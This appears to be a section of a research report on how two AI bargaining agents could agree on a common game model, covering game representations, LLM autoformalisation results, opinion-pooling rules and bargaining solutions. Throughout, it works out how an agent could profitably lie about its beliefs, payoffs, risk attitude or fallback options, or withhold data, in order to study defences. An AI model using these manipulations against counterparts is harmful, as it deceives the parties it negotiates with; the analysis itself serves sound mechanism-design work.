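| Game tree | Every sequence of moves and chance events, with payoffs at the end | In a large game, the paths its author had to cut |
| Partially observable stochastic game | States, how actions change them, what each player observes, and payoffs at each step | Any past event that the state does not record |
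| Game description language | Logical rules for legal moves, their effects and the final payoffs | Hidden information, in the original version |

The order of moves can matter as much as the payoffs. If agent 1 moves first in Chicken and agent 2 sees its move, agent 1 insists and agent 2 yields. If agent 2 moves first, the roles reverse. A four-cell table doesn't record the order of moves, so two agents could agree on all eight payoffs and still both claim to move first. Each gets 2 more by moving first than by moving second.

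A game tree groups together the points that a player cannot tell apart, in what game theorists call an information set. Each chance event in a tree has one probability, so any common prior has to appear there as a number. In the threat example, agents with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 would write different trees. The main drawback is size, since twenty two-way choices in a row produce over a million endings. A stochastic game avoids this by stating once how each action changes the state, but a promise made ten steps earlier is lost unless the state records it.

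Game description languages were developed for programs that learn to play unfamiliar games. An extension called GDL-II added hidden information. A later language, Ludii, can represent over 1,000 traditional games, according to *Grammar and Gameplay-aligned RL for Game Description Generation with LLMs* (2025). That range makes Ludii harder to use. *Boardwalk* (2025) describes an earlier project in which a language model had to work out a reduced grammar for each game before writing the game in Ludii.

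Two honest agents can also write the same game differently. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) points out that two descriptions with different symbols may represent the same game. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) notes that a tree for simultaneous moves can show either player going first, as long as the second can't see the first player's move. The agents need to match up such variants before treating a difference between reports as a disagreement.

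### Learned models of the world

Some agents plan with a learned model of how the world responds to their actions. If that model is computer code, another agent can read and run it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write such code. Gemini received the rules of a game in plain English and five recorded games, and wrote a program that computes the legal moves, their effects, what each player sees and the rewards. The recordings also supplied automatic tests, and Gemini revised the program until it passed them all or the attempts ran out.

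This worked for all five games without hidden information. In gin rummy, which has hidden cards and complicated scoring, the program still failed more than 20 per cent of the tests on new games after 500 calls to the language model, even though the recordings showed every card.

A bargaining agent is usually worse off, because it never sees what its counterpart is hiding. Lehrach and colleagues also tested this condition, in which the language model had to write an additional function that guesses the hidden part of the game. The tests checked only whether the guess would have produced what the player saw, so passing shows that a guess is possible, not that it is likely. In a bargaining game, the resulting code passed every test on the recorded games but failed about a third of the tests on new ones. The agents still played about as well as before, so designers who judge a game model by its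 agent's results may overrate it.

The rewards were also part of the recordings, whereas an agent that meets a stranger has no record of the stranger's payoffs.

### Translating a description

If the agents have a description of their situation in words, a language model can translate it into a formal game, a process called autoformalisation. The term comes from mathematics, and *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending it to other translations from informal language into formal representations.

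*Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) reports an early test on 110 descriptions of five standard two-player games. Half of the descriptions had no numerical payoffs, and most used unfamiliar settings such as business or warfare. With one worked example to follow, GPT-4o produced valid code for 108 of them. The researchers set aside five descriptions as incomplete or ambiguous, and 88 per cent of the remaining translations had the right meaning. Most of the errors were wrong payoffs.

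The same three researchers then ran a larger test with an automatic check, in *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each translated 86 per cent of descriptions correctly when payoffs were stated, but only 67 or 68 per cent when they weren't. Both models did worst on Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without stated payoffs, they got only 30 to 34 per cent of these translations right, perhaps because some descriptions named the winner without adding that the other player lost.

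Even correct translations can differ widely. When a description had no numbers, a translation passed if its payoffs were in the right order. One of the five games was Hawk-Dove, also called Chicken. If the other payoffs are 3, 2 and 1, then 0, −10 and −1,000 would all pass as the payoff for a collision. But in the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each insists half the time if that payoff is 0, one time in 12 if it is −10, and about one time in 1,000 if it is −1,000.

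Longer games with hidden information are harder to translate. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o on writing 18 games as trees, the largest with 30 endings. It first worked out which points a player can't tell apart, then wrote the whole tree and corrected it using error messages. It wrote a correct tree at least once in five tries for all 18 games, but on every try for only 11. Without the first step, it wrote a correct tree even once for only 2 of the 11 games with hidden information. With that step, 40 of the 55 attempts at those games were correct, summed across games. GPT-4o got Nuclear Crisis, a game with only six endings, right in two of five tries.

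The same method correctly translated all 112 descriptions in a set from Mensfelt's group, ten of them on the second try. But people checked each attempt by hand and stopped when one was right. Two agents in a dispute have nobody to tell them which attempt to keep.

In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) address this lack of an answer key. Their checks include 100 random playthroughs, which expose faults such as an unfinished game with no legal move. They also use about five sample playthroughs per game, which a stronger language model derives from the rules. Training against these checks made a small model better at writing games, though games with hidden information remained difficult. The sample playthroughs only test whether the two models interpret the rules the same way, so a mistake they share would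 pass.

Payoffs are the hardest part to check, because a description often doesn't specify them. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (2025) uses a separate, neutral language model to assign both players' payoffs at the end of each path. Two bargaining agents would disagree mainly about those payoffs, so they would first have to agree on which model assigns them.

Most of these success rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested current models on a related task, turning plain-language goals for testing video games into a formal planning language. The models were mostly right, but some failures came from ambiguous wording. Even a better model can't recover a payoff that the description leaves out, and it will preserve any slant in the description.

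### Estimating a game from simulations

Many learned world-models are networks that nobody can read, but designers can run them and see what they predict. That may be enough for empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates a small game from a simulator when the full game is too complicated to write down.

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use a version that starts with a few strategies and repeats three steps:

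1. Solve the current small game.
2. For each player, train a new strategy that does as well as possible against that solution.
3. Add the new strategies to the small game, and run the simulator to estimate their payoffs.

One of the test games is a negotiation over a pool of items. Each player has private values for the items and a private outside offer, which it receives if the talks fail. The players take turns making offers, and delay reduces everyone's payoff. They may also reveal whether their outside offer is high or low.

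Konicki and colleagues measure the quality of the small game by the regret of its solution in the full game. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing only its own strategy, and total regret is the sum across all players. In Chicken, mutual yielding has a total regret of 2, because each agent could gain 1 by insisting. In the negotiation game, average regret over 25 runs fell close to zero.

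A solution with low regret is stable in the full game, but the estimated payoffs may still be wrong elsewhere, and other solutions may be just as stable. Both coordinated outcomes in Chicken have zero regret, so two agents could each produce a perfect estimate by this measure and favour opposite outcomes. The small game also depends on what its builder leaves out. Konicki and colleagues, for example, deliberately excluded the chance events of some rounds when modelling a card game.

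### When several models fit the same behaviour

When designers can observe only an agent's behaviour, they can look for payoffs that would make that behaviour sensible, but many different sets of payoffs usually would. A model is unidentifiable if no amount of data from the setting could distinguish it from the alternatives. Clifton uses "weak identifiability" for the broader problem, which includes cases where there is too little data.

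Chicken has this problem. The table gives two versions of agent 1's payoffs, which differ only when agent 2 insists.

| | Agent 2 yields | Agent 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 yields** | 2 in both versions | 1 or −3 |
| **Agent 1 insists** | 3 in both versions | −10 or −14 |

In both versions, insisting raises agent 1's payoff by 1 if agent 2 yields and lowers it by 11 if agent 2 insists. Agent 1 therefore insists in either version whenever it thinks the chance that agent 2 will insist is below 1/12, so no one can tell from any record of its play in this game which version is true.

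The two versions still lead to different deals. Suppose the agents average their payoff tables and play the equilibrium with the largest total payoff, as in Clifton's toy example. If both report the first version, the two coordinated outcomes tie at 4. If agent 1 reports the second version, the averaged table gives a total of 4 when agent 1 insists and 2 when agent 2 does, so the agents play the outcome agent 1 prefers. Agent 1's designer might have chosen the second version in good faith or to get this outcome.

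The responder in an ultimatum game can lie in a similar way, because past refusals reveal only the sum of the responder's two motives. A responder whose dislike of unfair splits is 0.05 can claim that it is the full 0.2. A proposer who believes this will offer just over 0.2 in their single meeting, instead of just over 0.05. The lie earns the responder an extra 0.15 of the pot, and nothing the proposer has observed contradicts it.

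Clifton argues that the problem is worse among strategic agents because each may have a model of the other's model, which increases the number of explanations that fit the data, and because agents sometimes act to conceal what they want. He suggests choosing priors carefully and averaging over all the models that fit the data. An agent could apply the second idea by reporting every such model with a probability attached. But the data can't determine those probabilities, so the agent could distort them too.

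### When the agents use different categories

Agents may also disagree about what the actions and states are. Suppose one self-driving car counts slowing down as yielding, while another counts only a full stop. Both could report the same table for Chicken, agree who should yield, and still collide.

Earlier work looked at how agents might reconcile such differences. In *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (2011), Alice and Bob take turns proposing definitions of "vehicle". Bob starts by requiring a handlebar and Alice a steering wheel, and the talks fail if they run out of proposals before agreeing on one. *Flexible categorization for auditing using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2022) considers two simpler outcomes, in which the agents keep either only the features that both find relevant or every feature that at least one of them does.

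*Bargaining over a common categorisation* (LiCalzi and Maagli, 2015) models as a game how two agents with different categorisations agree on a common one. A disc represents everything the agents have to classify, and each agent divides it into left and right with a straight line. To settle on a common line, agent 1 chooses a top end between the top ends of the two original lines, and agent 2 chooses a bottom end between their bottom ends. Each agent wants the common line to reclassify as little of the disc as possible, compared with its own line.

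If the original lines don't cross, the agents' interests are directly opposed, and each keeps the end it controls where its own line had it. If the lines cross, an agent that refuses to move its end may lose more at the other. Suppose they cross at right angles in the centre. In the only equilibrium, each agent moves its end a quarter of the way towards the other's line. The common line then misses the centre and puts about 5 per cent of the disc in a category that both agents had agreed was wrong for it, which LiCalzi and Maagli call a retraction of consensus. Both agents would do better if each moved halfway, because each would then disagree with the common line over 25 per cent of the disc instead of about 30 per cent.

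The result applies only loosely to game models, because agents would care less about the area reclassified than about which deals the categories favour. The model also rules out lying, since each agent knows the other's original line. If the lines were private and did not cross, agent 1 could gain by claiming a line slightly further out than its real one. It could then place its end of the common line further out, which would bring most of that line closer to the one it really wants.

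### How honest error hides lies

In the Chicken example with noisy readings, the difference between two honest reports has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, noise units. If agent 1 distorts its report by one noise unit, that difference shifts by only one unit. Someone who sees one pair of reports, and starts out thinking a lie is as likely as not, can correctly judge whether agent 1 lied at most 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If the agents average their reports, agent 1 gains 0.52 per encounter from the lie.

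Repetition helps if the errors are independent. Over 100 encounters, the standard deviation of the average difference is only 0.14, so a constant lie of one unit stands out. But a misread description, a coarse simulator or a different category produces the same error every time. GPT-4o's success rate for descriptions without numbers is 68 per cent. Two agents with that rate, translating the same text separately, would both be right only 46 per cent of the time if their errors were unrelated. The real figure is probably higher, because some descriptions are harder than others for everyone.

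Comparing reports therefore can't show whether a distortion is a lie or a mistake if it is no larger than the differences that honest agents produce. Designers have to allow for at least that much difference when they choose the cut-off, or their agents will often refuse honest reports. Better instruments and more encounters can reduce the differences where the errors are random. Where several models fit all the data, neither helps, and the other side would need proof of which model the agent actually uses.

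## Merging two reports into one game

The merging rule turns the two agents' reports into one game. Where the reports disagree about facts, the rule has to combine two probabilities into one. Statisticians and philosophers call this problem *opinion pooling*, and most of their work on it assumes honest reports. Agents can also lie about how much they value an outcome, but beliefs about facts are hard to merge even when agents report their values honestly.

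In the threat example, the agents need a single probability that the threat is real. The threatener assigns 0.5, the target assigns 0.2, and the target gives in if the merged value is above 0.3. In the table below, *x* and *y* are the two reports. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and 0.2 gives odds of 0.25.

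| Rule | Merged value | With honest reports of 0.5 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging (linear pooling) | (*x* + *y*)/2 | 0.35, target gives in |
| Logarithmic pooling | Odds equal to √(odds of *x* × odds of *y*) | 0.33, target gives in |
| Multiplicative pooling | Odds equal to odds of *x* × odds of *y* | 0.20, no threat |
| Median with a fixed value *m* | The middle one of *x*, *y* and *m* | *m*, if *m* lies between 0.2 and 0.5 |
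| Fit to shared data | The value that best fits an agreed set of data | Depends only on the data |

So the choice of rule can decide who wins even when both agents are honest. Designers who already know what their agents believe will each argue for the rule that suits them, which is a reason to choose the rule beforehand. Elkin and Pettigrew survey the field in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) and find no rule that works for every occasion. They also cover returning a range instead of a single number. Here the range would be 0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0.3 and so leaves open whether the target should give in.

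### Averaging

Linear pooling gives each event *A* the merged probability *w* × *P*₁(*A*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*₂(*A*), where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the reports and *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. A weight of one half gives the plain average. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) describes a theorem that explains much of linear pooling's appeal. Suppose the merged probability of an event may depend only on the probabilities the agents report for that event, and merging two identical reports must leave them unchanged. If there are more than two possible states of the world, weighted averaging is the only rule that meets both requirements.

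As before, the target can defeat averaging by understating. If the threatener honestly reports 0.5, a report of 0 from the target lowers the average to 0.25, below the 0.3 threshold for giving in. The threatener can respond by exaggerating, since any report above 0.6 keeps the average above 0.3 whatever the target reports. If both go to extremes, they report 1 and 0 whatever they believe, so the reports carry no information and the average is 0.5. With unequal weights, the merged value is then the weight on the threatener's report, so the target gives in whenever that weight is above 0.3. The designers therefore settle the dispute when they choose the weights.

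Averaging can also distort the game when both agents are honest, because it doesn't preserve independence, as Dietrich and List point out. Suppose the agents also disagree about whether the target's backup systems work. The threatener puts the chance at 0.1 and the target at 0.9, and both think this is independent of whether the threat is real. In the averaged model, the probability that the backups work is 0.5, but it falls to 0.33 if the threat is real. A player in the merged game who learns that the threat is real should therefore trust the backups less, even though neither agent thinks the two are connected.

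### Logarithmic and multiplicative pooling

Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. In the threat example, the pooled odds are √(1 × 0.25) = 0.5, or a probability of one third. When there are more than two outcomes, the agents multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

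One advantage of logarithmic pooling is that the agents get the same result whether they merge their beliefs before or after they take in new evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this property external Bayesianity. Suppose both agents see something that is twice as likely if the threat is real. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.50 in either order. Averaging gives 0.50 if they update first and 0.52 if they merge first, so they would also have to agree on the order.

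Logarithmic pooling also makes better use of what each agent has ruled out. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. Two experts each search a different bed, find nothing, and divide almost all their probability between the other two. Averaging their reports gives the unsearched bed a probability of about 50 per cent, while logarithmic pooling gives it about 95 per cent.

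Multiplicative pooling treats each report as separate evidence. Dietrich and List favour it when the agents have private information, and logarithmic pooling when they rely on the same information. Under multiplicative pooling, two reported probabilities of 0.2 merge into about 0.06. That is right if both agents started from even odds and separate observations lowered each agent's probability to 0.2. If both had read the same document, the rule would count it twice.

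Logarithmic pooling is easier to manipulate than averaging because extreme reports count for more. Against an honest report of 0.5, the target must report 0.1 or less to win under averaging, but 0.15 is low enough under logarithmic pooling. A report of 0.001 makes the merged value about 0.03, compared with 0.25 under averaging. A report of 0 makes it 0 unless the threatener reports 1. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and counts it as an advantage, since each member of a group can block outcomes it detests. In the threat example, the target could use the veto to declare every threat a bluff. Multiplicative pooling is about as easy to manipulate, since the threatener only has to raise its report from 0.5 to 0.65 to win.

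If the threatener reports 1 and the target reports 0, logarithmic pooling gives no answer, because both outcomes get a probability of 0 and can't be rescaled to sum to 1. The designers would first have to restrict the reports to some range, and their choice would again determine the outcome. If the range is 0.01 to 0.99, opposite extreme reports give 0.5 and the target gives in. If it is 0.001 to 0.99, they give 0.24 and there is no threat.

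An agent can even change the logarithmic pool's result without changing its own answer to the question in dispute. Suppose the target has reported 0.15, so that the merged probability is just under 0.3. The threatener then proposes to split bluffs into threats by agents that lack the means to do harm and threats by agents that have the means but no commitment. The threatener gives these probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the target gives them 0.15 and 0.7. The merged probability that the threat is real rises to 0.35, and the target has to give in. Splitting the bluffs reduces their combined share because the agents disagree about how to divide them. This doesn't work with averaging, where only the reports about an event affect its merged probability.

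### The median with a fixed value

An extreme report moves an average further than a moderate one does, but it often has no extra effect on a median. Two reports have no middle one, so the designers add a fixed value and take the median of the three. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed when such rules remove the incentive to lie. Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, restate his result for a scale from 0 to 1. If a rule must treat two agents alike and return the shared value when their reports match, then neither agent can ever gain by a false report exactly when the rule takes the median of the two reports and one fixed value.

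The condition is that each agent has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that it has one ideal result and never prefers a result further from that ideal to a nearer one on the same side. An honest report states the ideal. Suppose two delivery robots estimate the chance of ice on a road at 0.2 and 0.5, and each wants to plan with a figure as close as possible to its own estimate. If the fixed value is 0.4, the median is also 0.4. The robot that estimates 0.2 can't lower the result by reporting less, because 0.4 stays in the middle, and reporting more than 0.4 would raise the result. Similarly, the robot that estimates 0.5 can't raise the result by reporting more, and reporting less than 0.4 would lower it.

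Unlike the robots, bargaining agents usually don't want the merged value to match their beliefs. The target does best with a merged value of 0.3 or less, whatever it believes, and the threatener does best with a value above 0.3. Moulin's theorem still holds, but it only ensures that the target has no reason to hide its wish for a low number. Suppose the fixed value is 0.2 and the agents believe 0.5 and 0.4. If both report their beliefs, the median is 0.4 and the target gives in. If the target reports 0 instead, the median is 0.2 and there is no threat, and no report by the threatener can change that. With a fixed value of 0.4, the threatener can always get a merged value above 0.3 by reporting 1. If the target reports 0 and the threatener reports 1, the merged value is the fixed value.

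Taking the median of the two reports and a fixed value limits how much a liar can gain, because the result always lies between the fixed value and the other agent's report. This matters most for quantities without an upper limit, where a large enough lie can move an average anywhere. In Chicken with noisy readings, suppose the agents take the median of their two reported readings and 0. If both reports favour the same outcome, the agents choose it. Otherwise the median is 0 and they toss a public coin. A liar that always claims the largest possible difference in its own favour gets its preferred outcome half of the time and a coin toss otherwise. An honest agent that meets this liar gets an average payoff of 1.5. If the agents averaged their reports instead, the honest agent's payoff would fall towards 1 as the lie grew.

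Laraki and Varloot extend the method to whole probability distributions over ordered outcomes, such as levels of harm. For each level, each report implies a probability that the harm will not exceed it. The agents can take the median of those two probabilities and a fixed value as the merged probability, as long as the fixed values don't fall as the level rises. If each agent wants the merged probability at every level to be close to its own, neither can gain by misreporting, even if nobody knows in advance which level will matter. Laraki and Varloot intend the method for decisions where payments for accuracy are impossible, because the event is far in the future or a mistake could be catastrophic. This could well be true of decisions involving powerful AI systems, but an agent that benefits from a particular answer would still exaggerate.

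### Fitting one value to shared data

Clifton suggests that agents adopt the value that best fits their shared data, which leaves their beliefs out of the calculation. The designers measure fit with a loss function, a formula for how badly a probability matches the data, and the best value has the smallest total loss.

Suppose both agents know of 20 earlier threats that targets refused, and the threateners carried out 7 of them. The agents can estimate the probability *p* that a refused threat is carried out by minimizing a loss function over these cases. A common one is the logarithmic loss, which adds −log *p* for each threat that was carried out and −log(1 − *p*) for each bluff. The total is −7 log *p* − 13 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = 7/20 = 0.35. Each agent can calculate this itself and check the other's answer. Lying about its own belief can't change the result, because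 the formula doesn't use that belief. The method therefore has even the dominant-strategy guarantee as far as the shared data are concerned.

The disputes are then about the choices the formula depends on. With the same 20 cases, each of the changes below would lower the merged value to below 0.3 and save the target from the threat.

| Change | Merged value |
|---|---|
| **Loss:** use the absolute error, which charges 1 − *p* for a real threat and *p* for a bluff | 0 |
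| **Model class:** allow different rates for large demands (5 real out of 8) and small ones (2 out of 12), when the present demand is small | 0.17 |
| **Data selection:** count only the latest ten threats, 2 of them real | 0.20 |
| **Withheld data:** add four more bluffs that only the threatener has seen | 0.29 |

Designers can fix the loss, the model class and the selection of data before they know whom each choice will favour. Clifton notes that two agents may estimate different models even from the same dataset, so the designers have to be thorough. For a large neural network, for instance, they may also have to fix how training starts. Withheld data are a harder problem, because no formula can use cases that an agent keeps to itself, and a threatener that knows of four more bluffs has an incentive to withhold them. Threateners could also influence the record itself, because if later encounters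 will use it, each threat they carry out makes the next one more effective.

The designers also cannot use data to settle a question when several answers fit the data equally well, as with the two versions of agent 1's payoffs in Chicken. They would need a tie-breaking rule, and each agent would benefit from a different one.

An agent might also refuse to accept the result. A merged value of 0.35 obliges the target to give in and lose 3, although it expects to lose only 2 by refusing. Unless the target concludes from the record that its own belief was wrong, it expects to do worse than under its default policy, and the procedure breaks the participation guarantee. The designers could commit the agent in advance to accept whatever value the data give, but they would do so only if they trusted the data more than the agent's judgement.

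### Merging beliefs and values separately

A merged game needs payoffs as well as probabilities. It seems natural to merge the agents' beliefs by one rule and their values by another, and then to choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this approach has a basic flaw. They required four things:

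- The merged beliefs depend only on the agents' beliefs.
- The merged values depend only on the agents' values.
- If all agents hold the same belief, the merged belief is that belief.
- The procedure never picks an option when all agents prefer another.

The only procedures that always meet these requirements are dictatorial ones, which adopt one agent's beliefs and ignore everyone else's. The theorem holds even when every agent reports honestly, so better incentives for honesty can't change the result.

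Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts a classic example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between options *x* and *y*, whose value depends on which of two states the world is in.

| | Alice, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 1 | Bob, state 2 | Average, state 1 | Average, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
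| **Value of *x*** | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| **Value of *y*** | 1 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Alice expects 4.4 from *x* and 5.0 from *y*. Bob expects 4.1 from *x* and 6.9 from *y*. Both prefer *y*, but in the averaged model *x* is worth 6 and *y* 4.45, so playing the merged game leads to *x*. Alice and Bob would both want to abandon the merged game.

The weight such unanimity deserves is debatable. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to let the duel go ahead. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose requiring a merging rule to respect unanimity only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. With that weaker requirement, the impossibility disappears, and a rule can average both beliefs and values. The philosopher Isaac Levi,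 whose proposal Metschl also discusses, would count only shared preferences that each agent would keep after adopting the other's probabilities. Alice and Bob's shared preference fails this test, since each would prefer *x* if they adopted the other's beliefs.

The duel resembles the conflicts that a common model should prevent. Suppose two agents could fight over a prize worth 1, at a cost of 0.3 each, and each thinks it would win with probability 0.9. Each expects 0.6 from fighting and prefers that to an even split. In the averaged model, each wins with probability 0.5, so a fight is worth only 0.2 to each and the merged game leads to the split. The designers would welcome this result, even though it overrides what both agents want. But unlike a government that forbids a duel, the merged game can't bind agents that haven't joined it. Each agent expects 0.5 from joining and 0.6 from fighting,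 so it will stay out unless the other's report makes it less confident of winning.

Two later results narrow the choice further. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) also requires the merged preferences to change by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. If the rule is continuous and minimally respects unanimity, it must then average the agents' values and take a geometric mean of their beliefs, as in logarithmic pooling. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) instead consider rules under which no agent ever gains by lying about its beliefs or values. If such a rule also chooses the agents' favourite plan whenever they share one, then in every state of the world it must give some agent its favourite outcome. In Chicken, this rules out mutual yielding as a compromise, though the agents could still let an uncertain event decide which of them insists.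 If the plan must also be efficient by the agents' own beliefs, the rule must be a dictatorship.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of pooling rule depends most on what the agents want from the merged value. If both want it to be accurate, as two designers might when planning for a flood that threatens both, neither has a reason to lie, and they can choose a rule by how well it combines honest reports. Logarithmic pooling is better when the agents interpret the same evidence differently, and multiplicative pooling is better when they hold separate evidence and started from even odds. Averaging is harder to justify as a way to find the truth, but Dietrich and List defend it as a fair procedure. It is also the safest of the three when the agents might argue over categories.

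The median suits agents that each want the merged value close to their own estimate. It is also a reasonable precaution for designers who are unsure of the other side's motives, if they can accept the fixed value when both agents exaggerate.

When the agents want opposite answers, as in the threat example, but share a large record, fitting is the best of these methods because it is the only one whose result still depends on the facts. Both sides have to agree on the formula before they know what the record will show. If only one agent knows the facts that matter, fitting can't use them, and the pooling rules give that agent a reason to exaggerate. The designers then need a way to check what the agent reports or penalize it for being wrong.

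## Solving the merged game

Once the two reports are merged into one game, the agents still need a solution rule to choose their actions. Clifton's toy example uses the *welfare-optimal equilibrium*, the Nash equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Clifton also allows rules that pick an outcome at random. The choice of rule affects honesty because each rule depends on different features of the payoffs, and an agent gains by lying about those features.

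### What each rule depends on

Most of the alternatives come from the bargaining theory that John Nash began in 1950, which Kıbrıs (2008) surveys in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs from every possible agreement, including lotteries between agreements, and the disagreement point, which is the payoffs the players get if either refuses to agree. A player's gain is its payoff from the agreement minus its payoff at the disagreement point.

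Suppose two agents divide one unit of a good and get nothing if they disagree. Agent 1's payoff equals its share. Agent 2's payoff is the square root of its share, so it is risk averse and prefers half the good for certain (worth 0.71) to an even chance of the whole (worth 0.5). The table shows the share agent 2 gets if it honestly reports its payoff from a share *x* as √*x*, and if it misreports it as *x* or 2*x*.

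| Rule | Picks the agreement with | Honest, √*x* | Claims *x* | Claims 2*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total payoff | 0.25 | Any share, since all tie | 1 |
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the most each agent could gain | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The utilitarian rule maximises total payoff over all outcomes, while the welfare-optimal equilibrium rule does so only over equilibria. Both reward exaggeration. In Chicken, an agent that reports double its true payoffs breaks the tie at a total payoff of 4 in its own favour, even after averaging. The egalitarian rule rewards understatement. If agent 2 claims that its share *x* of the good is worth only *x*/2, it gets two thirds of the good.

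Nobody could prove either lie from the agent's behaviour, because an agent with payoffs of 2*x* makes exactly the same choices as one with payoffs of *x*. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid the problem because they are scale invariant, meaning that the agreement stays the same if an agent multiplies all its payoffs by a positive number or adds a constant to them. This is a good reason to prefer them for agents whose payoffs have no common unit.

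A rule that used only each agent's ranking of the agreements would also prevent lies about risk. But Kıbrıs reports a proof by Lloyd Shapley that, for two agents and infinitely many agreements, the only such rules always favour the same agent or always choose disagreement. More such rules exist when there are finitely many agreements.

Designers may disagree about which rule to use, since agent 1 does better under the Nash rule and agent 2 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs describes a game that addresses this, which Eric van Damme analysed in 1986. Each player names a rule. If the two rules conflict, the players discard every agreement that gives someone more than it asked for, apply both rules to what remains, and repeat the process. In the example, agent 1 asks for 0.67 of the good under the Nash rule and agent 2 asks for 0.38 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. After one round of discarding, the Nash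 rule still gives agent 2 a third, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now gives it only 0.36, and further rounds bring that down to a third. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name the Nash rule. The argument assumes that they already agree on the payoffs.

Unlike the welfare-optimal equilibrium, the bargaining rules can pick an outcome that an agent would rather abandon. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) shows what can happen if nobody enforces the result. Two agents collect data at a cost of 1 per unit and swap it one for one. Agent 1 earns 100 if it ends up with 10 units, and agent 2 earns 20 if it ends up with 8. If both are honest, the rule assigns them 6 and 4 units to collect, and agent 1 nets 94. If agent 1 claims that data are worthless to it, the rule assigns it 0 units and agent 2 8 units. Agent 1 then ignores its assignment, collects 5, swaps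 them for 5 of agent 2's, and nets 95.

### Two lies that work on the Nash rule

An agent can gain by lying about its attitude to risk under the Nash rule, because the rule maximizes the product of the agents' reported gains. If agent 2 gets a share *t* and reports truthfully, the product is (1 − *t*)√*t*, which is largest where 1 − *t* = 2*t*, so *t* = 1/3. If agent 2 claims to be risk neutral, the product becomes (1 − *t*)*t*, which is largest at *t* = 1/2. The lie raises agent 2's true payoff from 0.58 to 0.71 and lowers agent 1's from 0.67 to 0.5. Under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, a player does better against a more risk-averse opponent, so each wants to appear less risk-averse than it is.

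When there are several goods, an agent can also lie about which ones it wants. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) examines small lies under the egalitarian rule. The profitable lies understate the value of what the agent will receive and overstate the value of what it will give up. In one example, an agent that values an item at 3 gets all of it by claiming a value of 2.5.

An agent can also lie about its disagreement payoff. Suppose two risk-neutral agents divide 100, and both get nothing if talks fail. The Nash rule gives each 50. If agent 2 claims that it would get 20 without a deal, the rule maximises *x*(100 − *x* − 20), where *x* is agent 1's share, so agent 1 gets 40 and agent 2 gets 60. If the agents claim disagreement payoffs of *c*₁ and *c*₂, agent 2 gets 50 + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2, so it gains half the amount by which it overstates its payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky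 and egalitarian rules give the same result here.

If both claim 20, the lies cancel and each gets 50 again, but each can still gain by claiming more until the two claims add up to 100. Above that, no deal satisfies both. Claims of 20 and 80 are therefore an equilibrium, as are 50 and 50 or any other pair that adds up to 100. Both claiming 100 is also an equilibrium, but with no deal, because either agent would have to lower its claim to 0 to make a deal possible and would then get nothing. The agents are in effect playing what Nash called a demand game, in which each names an amount and both get what they named if the amounts are compatible. Because this game has many equilibria, the agents face another equilibrium selection problem.

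The same lie works in Chicken, where the crude default policies are worth −1 to each agent. If agents can bind themselves to a lottery between the two coordinated outcomes, the Nash rule gives each an average of 2. An agent that convinces the other that its own default is worth 1 receives 3. The welfare-optimal equilibrium does not depend on disagreement payoffs, so this lie does not affect it, but agents can exploit it by exaggerating the scale of their payoffs.

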